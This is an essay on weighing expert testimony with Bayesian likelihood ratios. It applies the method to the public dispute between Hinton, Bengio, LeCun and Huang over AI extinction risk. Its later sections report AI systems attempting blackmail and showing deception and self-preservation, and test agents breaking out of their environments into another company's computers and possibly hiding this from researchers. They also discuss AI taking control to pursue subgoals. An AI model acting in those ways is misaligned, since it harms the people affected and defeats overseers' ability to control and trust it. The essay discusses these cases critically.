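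Bayesian probability theory lets us calculate how much an expert's word should change our confidence in a claim. Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016) recast Walton's scheme as a Bayesian network, a diagram that links variables by conditional probabilities, in which the expert's expertise and trustworthiness both affect how strongly the assertion supports the claim. The basic calculation needs only three numbers: the probability of the claim before the expert speaks, the probability that the expert would assert it if it were true, and the probability that they would assert it if it were false.

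Suppose each of 1,000 claims has a 30% chance of being true, so that about 300 are true and 700 are false. A good expert asserts a claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, so she asserts about 240 of the true claims and 140 of the false ones. Since about 240 of the 380 claims she asserts are true, her word should raise our confidence in a claim from 30% to about 63%.

The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable her assertion is if the claim is true than if it is false, here 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Bayes's theorem then gives a short rule:

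odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are 3 to 7, and multiplying them by 4 gives 12 to 7, which is again a probability of 63%. For a poor expert who asserts true claims with probability 0.55 and false ones with probability 0.45, the ratio is only about 1.2.

| What the listener hears | True claims remaining | False claims remaining | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 300 | 700 | 30% |
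| The poor expert asserts the claim | 165 | 315 | 34% |
| The good expert asserts it | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| The good expert asserts it and someone merely repeats her | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| Two good, independent experts assert it | 192 | 28 | 87% |
| One good expert asserts it and an equally good, independent one denies it | 48 | 112 | 30% |

Mizrahi is right that the poor expert's word hardly changes the listener's confidence, but this isn't true of the good expert. The listener's final confidence also depends on how likely the claim was beforehand. The good expert would raise a claim with a 5% chance of being true to only about 17%, so a listener can take her seriously and still think she is probably mistaken.

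The calculation can also include doubts about honesty. Suppose a surveyor is as skilled as the good expert, but there is an even chance that the seller is paying him to call any house dry. He would then say "dry" with probability 0.9 if the house is dry and 0.6 if it is damp. The ratio falls from 4 to 1.5, and his word raises our confidence that the house is dry from 30% to only 39%. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are open to much the same cognitive biases as novices. If so, that is a reason to lower the ratio, but an expert's word becomes worthless only if bias makes her as likely to assert a claim when it is false as when it is true.

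### When more experts add nothing

Carneades, the program that Walton helped to develop, could not add up separate arguments. Bayes's theorem lets us add them up if the experts are independent, meaning that one expert's mistakes don't make the same mistakes more likely in the other. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, so even a thousand of them agreeing gives us no more reason to believe him. The textbook authors who repeated Painter's figure of 24 pairs of chromosomes were in much the same position. Most real cases lie between full independence and complete dependence. For example, two engineers who trained at the same school may share some errors and not others.

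A speaker can also make an expert's word nearly worthless by choosing whom to quote. Suppose Anna consults ten independent engineers, each as reliable as the good expert above, and quotes one who calls the chimney unsafe. If the chimney is unsafe, she is almost certain to find such an engineer. But if it is safe, each engineer still has a 20% chance of calling it unsafe, so the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 89%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.1, and a listener who knows how Anna chose the quote, but not what the other nine engineers said, should raise their confidence that the chimney is unsafe only from 30% to 32%.

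### How a layperson can choose between experts

Ben does not know that an engineer's ratio is 4. Nor can he easily answer Walton's questions, because judging how credible an engineer is, or whether her evidence supports what she says, seems to take another engineer. Goldman took up this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), where a novice has to choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

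- the arguments that the two experts give for their own views and against each other's
- the agreement of other experts with one side or the other
- what people who can assess expertise think of each expert, including the credentials they have awarded
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' past records

Ben may not follow a calculation about mortar, but he can notice that one engineer answers every objection while the other changes the subject. This evidence is risky, because a fluent speaker can seem to win an argument that a specialist would say he lost. Ben could also count how many experts agree with each engineer, but the count means less if their opinions aren't independent. Credentials help only if he has reason to trust whoever awarded them.

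Past records are the best of the five where they exist. A person who can't calculate an eclipse can still check whether one happens at the predicted time. If an astronomer has been right about many eclipses, that person has good grounds for believing her next prediction without understanding her method. Seidel likewise thinks studies of experts' records are valuable because they help laypeople decide whom to trust. But records are of little use for judging a prediction about the next century or about an event that has never happened before.

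Walton's six questions do not directly cover past accuracy or independence, which supports a deeper criticism. Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton’s Argument Schemes*, objects to Walton's method of collecting common kinds of argument, sorting the good from the bad and writing each kind up in a standard form. Lumer concludes that the resulting schemes are neither effective nor truly justified. He would start from the purpose of arguments, which he takes to be leading people to justified beliefs, and use it to work out what a good argument needs.

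*Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme-based account of argument* (2022) makes the related complaint that most work on judging appeals to experts ignores the research on how experts perform. It uses studies of what makes experts reliable to rebuild Walton's questions, then puts the new questions into a Bayesian network.

Likelihood ratios seem the right way to repair Walton's list of questions. Most of his questions belong there because the answers change the ratio, which measures how much more readily an expert asserts a claim when it is true than when it is false. Skill, field, honesty and evidence all affect this ratio, while the question about other experts brings in further assertions, each with its own ratio. The same reasoning supports adding three questions: how often has the expert been right on this kind of task, did the experts who agree reach their views separately,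 and how did the speaker come to quote this one? The kind of task matters more than how far ahead the expert is looking. Astronomers can predict the return of Halley's Comet decades in advance, whereas Tetlock's experts struggled to predict the next few years of politics.

### When the listener knows the argument

*Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes a point similar to Mizrahi's remark about cutting out the middleman, but more exactly. Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons. It makes sense to believe the geologist and doubt the teenager. But if a speaker sets out the whole argument, the listener can judge the argument instead, and the speaker's identity should matter much less.

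Yudkowsky's reasoning is causal. The truth of a claim affects how good the arguments for it are, and the quality of the arguments affects what experts believe. An expert's belief is then evidence of the truth only because it is a sign that good arguments exist. Once the listener knows exactly how good the arguments are, the sign carries no further information:

P(claim | argument and expert's belief) = P(claim | argument)

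In probability terms, the argument "screens off" the authority. In Locke's simple example, a listener who has worked through the proof about the triangle hardly needs the mathematician's word for it.

Yudkowsky accepts that the screening is seldom complete. A good authority is more likely to know of evidence on the other side, and a listener can't tell from the argument alone what the speaker left out. Judging a step may also take intuitions that come only with decades of practice. The Getty kouros illustrates the first difficulty. A visitor who followed every step of Margolis's reasoning about the statue's surface could still not have known that a laboratory could produce the same change. A marine chemist's doubts would have been worth hearing even before she ran the experiment.

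Listeners also make mistakes. A student who finds no error in a forty-page proof may have missed one, so he should be more confident in the proof if three specialists checked it separately and also found none. Their agreement would add almost nothing to his confidence in a four-line proof.

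## How strong is an appeal to Hinton, Bengio or LeCun on AI risk?

In September 2026 an interviewer on the BBC's *Newsnight* asked the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (not the Hinton who answered Mizrahi) whether the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was more than 10%. *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (The News International, 2026) quotes his reply as "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me." He added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

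Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, in which networks of simple units learn from examples. Today's leading AI systems all use it, but the three disagree about where it is heading. CBS News quoted Bengio's warning in its headline, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026). LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

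Two weeks after the BBC interview, the journalist Ezra Klein asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, about Hinton's usual estimate of 10 to 20%. Huang replied that the "10 percent chance is not grounded on science" and that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). He also said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton answered in October that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He compared the risk to a 10% chance that a bus will crash, and said that someone who heard of it "wouldn't get on the bus" (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*).

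Huang's remark about scientists is correct, and Hinton had already conceded most of it in August, when he told CNN that such figures amount to a "wild guess". But a few days before the podcast came out, Huang gave a figure of his own, telling CBS that "there is a 0% chance" that 2030 will be the end of the world (Hong 2026, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*). His figure covers a shorter period than Hinton's estimate, so the two do not flatly contradict each other, but Huang gave no calculation either.

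The software engineer Bryan Cantrill thought Klein was the one at fault. In *Fool's Expertise* (2026), he paraphrases Klein's repeated question to Huang as "how could he disagree with pioneers like Hinton?" That is a fair appeal to expertise if it means "What does Huang know that Hinton doesn't?", but it is the argument from dignity that Locke described if it means that Huang has no business contradicting someone so eminent.

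### What did the pioneers actually assert?

Of Walton's six critical questions, the one about what the expert said has to come first here, because the press has reported Hinton's view in several ways. Hinton told the BBC that somebody else's figure for the risk was reasonable, but then denied that anyone could estimate it properly. The News International introduced this answer by reporting that he had put the risk at over 10%. It attributes the figure Hinton called reasonable to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, while 凤凰网's *"AI教父"辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report on the same interview, attributes it to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. By the next morning, the headline of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, had omitted Hinton's doubts.

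Sources also disagree about what Hinton's 10 to 20% refers to. Fortune reported it in April 2025 as the chance of AI taking over. Rogelberg's *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame* (2026) reports it as the chance of AI wiping out humans once it surpasses them. Scribner calls it the chance of "societal collapse". *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), a conference summary from dig.watch, reports that Hinton gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years. These are different events, since machines could take control without killing anyone and many people could survive a societal collapse.

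Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superhuman AI would kill everyone, report a much higher figure for Hinton than the 10 to 20% he usually gives in public. In an online supplement to the book, *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, they write that his "independent personal assessment" puts the odds of AI killing us all above 50%. The word "independent" suggests that this is his view before allowing for colleagues who disagree, and that 10 to 20% is his view after allowing for them. If so, anyone who averages the lower figure with LeCun's view counts the sceptics twice. A speaker who cites Hinton for "more than 50%" should at least mention that he usually gives the lower figure in public.

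Hinton's firmest claim is that the risk is not tiny. In 2025 he said the chance was more than 1% and less than 99%, and he told the BBC that it would be foolish to say 1%. When an interviewer pressed him for a number some years ago, he laughed and said it was "somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent", then settled on "not inconceivable". The LessWrong post *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote* criticizes newspapers for repeating that phrase without the rest. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% figure can simply be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside AI laboratories. On this reading, Hinton means that the risk is too large to ignore, and "10%" is a rough way of saying so.

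Treating a probability as a prediction, as Huang did, is also a mistake. If humanity is still here in 2036, that won't refute Hinton's 10%, which implied a 90% chance of survival. Nobody can therefore check his figure against the outcome as they could check an eclipse forecast. The bus comparison partly avoids this problem. A passenger would refuse a bus with even a 1% chance of crashing, so the argument still works if the risk is lower than 10%. But a passenger loses little by missing a bus, whereas Hinton himself expects AI to bring immense benefits, including new medical treatments. The decision to "get on" therefore depends on those benefits as well as the risk.

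In the Fortune interview, LeCun said he wasn't worried "at all" about human extinction. The headline attributes "zero concerns" about extinction to him, but in the article that phrase refers to a recent series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. Neither phrase is a probability, since a person can be unworried about something and still think it has a small chance of happening.

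### Does building AI qualify someone to forecast its effects?

The claim that AI may cause human extinction combines several others. AI systems would have to become more capable than people, they would have to pursue aims that nobody intended, companies and governments would have to fail to stop them, and the failure would have to kill everyone. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun's decades of work on neural networks bear on the first two claims. The other two depend on computer security, politics and biology, where none of the three has special expertise.

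*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, examines how much weight the pioneers' views should carry. Its author had a friend who came to worry about AI largely because Hinton did. According to the post, each pioneer has worked on deep learning for 30 to 40 years, but so have other people, and the researchers who build the newest models know more about the details. The pioneers stand out because they correctly backed neural networks when most of the field preferred symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules, and they kept going through a lean period from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s.

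The author then qualifies this credit. The pioneers were drawn to neural networks because they resemble the brain, which the author thinks is probably not why the networks succeed. Like almost everyone else, the pioneers also failed to foresee how fast AI would advance after about 2018. The author concludes that there are "no real experts" in forecasting the dangers of advanced AI, at least none comparable to physicists predicting what an atomic bomb could do. The pioneers deserve more weight than most other sources, but any single expert deserves less weight here than on most other questions, so the friend changed his mind too sharply.

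This seems about right, and it applies equally to LeCun. His reassurance about the escaped agents rests on a judgment about computer security, that the laboratories designed their test environments badly. Huang's success in running a chip company qualifies him to speak about chips, but not necessarily about AI risk.

Cantrill's objection to Hinton is stricter. He argues that Hinton is making claims far outside his field, and cites Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists, which he describes as a prediction that radiology would cease to exist by 2021. Hinton's forecast was narrower. He said people should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, deep learning would do better than they did. That was still bad advice, since hospitals continue to train and hire radiologists ten years later. Hinton knew about image recognition but not about the radiologist's job, which,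 as Cantrill points out, involves much more than interpreting images.

That explains the error well and is a reason to discount Hinton's forecasts about employment, such as his September 2025 warning that AI would create massive unemployment (Fortune, 2025). It is a weaker reason to discount his claim that AI systems may develop aims of their own, because that claim is about how the systems behave.

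LeCun also made a famous prediction that turned out wrong. In 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

Hinton's errors have also gone in both directions. He expected AI to overtake radiologists too soon, but he used to think a catastrophe was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now says 10 or perhaps fewer. A listener therefore can't correct for his errors by assuming that he exaggerates. Huang's "all of his predictions" is wrong as well, since Hinton long believed that neural networks would succeed, and they did. As for Bengio, CBS News calls him the most cited scientist alive. Citations show how much other researchers have used his work, and a scientist can earn them without making a forecast.

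None of these records includes many relevant forecasts. When asked in August 2026 about the world ten years from then, Hinton said, "We have no idea what's going to happen" (Fore, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' says billionaires like Elon Musk are right*).

### What does each speaker stand to gain?

Huang has the largest financial interest. Nvidia is the most valuable company in the world because AI companies buy its chips, and a slowdown in AI development would probably cut its sales. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and later founded the company AMI Labs. He says AI needs a new kind of system that understands the physical world, so he gains if investors think today's language models are limited. He would also lose if fear of AI led to heavy regulation.

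Hinton sold a company to Google and worked there until 2023. His warnings bring him attention, but they also cast doubt on the technology he is known for, so self-interest explains them poorly. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI and depends on donors, who are more likely to give if they think AI is dangerous.

An expert's interest in the outcome lowers the likelihood ratio of their testimony, as it did for the surveyor whom the seller might be paying, though it doesn't show that they are lying or even mistaken. So Huang's reassurance should count for less than LeCun's, and LeCun's for somewhat less than it would if he were still only a professor.

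Both sides also accuse their opponents of hidden motives, with little evidence. Huang told CBS that people who build AI and warn of catastrophe "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", then said he didn't know what their motives were. The charge doesn't fit Hinton, because he no longer works for an AI company. LeCun says that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he means effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Some of them do belong to it, but people may join a movement because they already find its arguments convincing, so membership alone is weak evidence of bias.

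### How far do other experts agree?

The three pioneers are split two to one, so a speaker on either side can quote a Turing Award winner. Quoting one without mentioning the others is much like Anna quoting the one engineer in ten who agreed with her.

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to adopt the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

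Some people who are unconcerned about AI risk probably haven't done the reading. But worry could also lead to reading, because people who worry about AI have a reason to study the subject, and people who find the idea silly stop early. LeCun is a clear exception, since he debated instrumental convergence in public with Bengio and others in 2019 and was not persuaded.

Katja Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Hinton's 10% is therefore well within the range of his colleagues' views. The survey is old for this field, though, and opinions may have changed a good deal since.

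The same survey also supports Hinton's remark that nobody knows how to make these estimates. The median answer was 5% when the researchers asked about AI causing extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, but 10% when they asked other respondents about the same outcome arising from a failure to control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely.

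Open letters are weaker evidence than surveys. In October 2026 Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that more than 300 AI scientists signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. A signature count leaves out those who saw the letter and declined, so 400 could be most of the scientists who saw it or a small fraction. Worried people are more likely to sign, and some may sign because Hinton did. Signing the 2026 letter also doesn't imply a belief that extinction is likely, since someone who thinks it very unlikely could still want hacking models contained.

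Yudkowsky and Soares argue that experts in a mature technical field don't disagree this much about how a machine will behave. Nearly all the Manhattan Project scientists, who built the first atomic bombs, would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war risked catastrophe. The division over AI suggests to Yudkowsky and Soares that the field is at the stage of alchemy. AI companies "grow" powerful systems by training them, without understanding how they work inside, so the field's immaturity doesn't offer the usual reassurance that dangerous technology is far off. Physicists who still argued about the nature of matter, by contrast, were nowhere near building a bomb.

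Part of this is persuasive. If engineers can build something without understanding it, their disagreement about its safety is not reassuring. But experts in mature fields also disagree about the future. Seismologists understand earthquakes fairly well and still cannot say when the next large one will strike. Hinton and LeCun agree on a great deal about how neural networks learn, and much of their disagreement is about systems nobody has built yet. The Manhattan Project comparison also concerns the effects of a war fought with weapons of known power, which is an easier question.

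An immature field would produce disagreement either way, whether AI turned out to be deadly or harmless, so the disagreement hardly favours either outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it doesn't establish their thesis. But it also counts against anyone who is very confident, including Huang, whose estimate is 0%, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves, whose book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

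### What reasons do they give?

Hinton's main reason is that an AI system with a harmless goal may work out harmful subgoals. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his example of a system asked to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that its users wanted a better world to live in, but it might still protect itself or take control to finish the job. Hinton adds that AI systems have attempted blackmail when a person threatened their task. When Bengio launched LawZero, he also pointed to signs of deception and self-preservation in the leading models.

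LeCun answers that a takeover is science fiction. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (박, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Seoul that current AI isn't clever enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it only reproduces existing knowledge. He also said that AI improves gradually in many areas, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear. His claim about existing knowledge already looks doubtful, because a few weeks earlier Anthropic had announced that its model Claude helped to discover a new enzyme system with properties like those of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. His point about gradual progress is better, since slow change would give people time to notice and fix problems, although Hinton's shrinking timescale suggests that change may not be slow.

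Hinton and LeCun both cite an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton thinks it shows agents working together and deceiving the people in charge of them. LeCun says "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," and calls such incidents "totally preventable" with better-designed test environments. He may be right about prevention. But if the agents conspired to hide what they did from the researchers, as Hinton says, it is hard to say they were doing exactly what they were asked.

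The incident makes it more believable that AI agents will evade controls, but neither it nor the other reasons provide a way to calculate the chance of extinction. The pioneers' evidence is therefore strong enough to make the danger a serious question, but it doesn't support any particular percentage.

Hinton and Huang are closer on what to do about AI risk than their quarrel over numbers suggests. Hinton wants independent evaluators to test AI models. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Huang, in the same interview in which he attacked Hinton, backed auditors and said that companies that can't control their models shouldn't release them.

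### A bad citation and a good one

Suppose Anna tells Ben, "The Nobel Prize winner who invented AI predicts a 10% chance that it will kill us all by 2036. Who are you to argue?" Hinton did win a Nobel Prize, but he is one of many people who developed AI. Anna presents his comment on someone else's estimate as his own prediction and omits his statement that nobody knows how to make one. She doesn't mention LeCun, and her last sentence tries to shame Ben into silence. Ben can conclude from what she says only that a famous scientist is worried.

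She could instead say: "Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the networks behind today's AI, thinks a 10% chance of extinction is not unreasonable, though he says nobody can estimate it properly. His reason is that AI systems may adopt harmful subgoals, and some have already been caught deceiving people in tests. Bengio is also worried, but LeCun, who knows the technology as well as they do, is not."

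This version gives Ben a defeasible reason to believe that extinction from AI is a real possibility, serious enough to justify examining the arguments and paying for safety tests. It doesn't justify believing that the chance is 10%. He can reject even the weaker conclusion if he finds a good reply to the argument about subgoals, and Anna has told him where to look for one.
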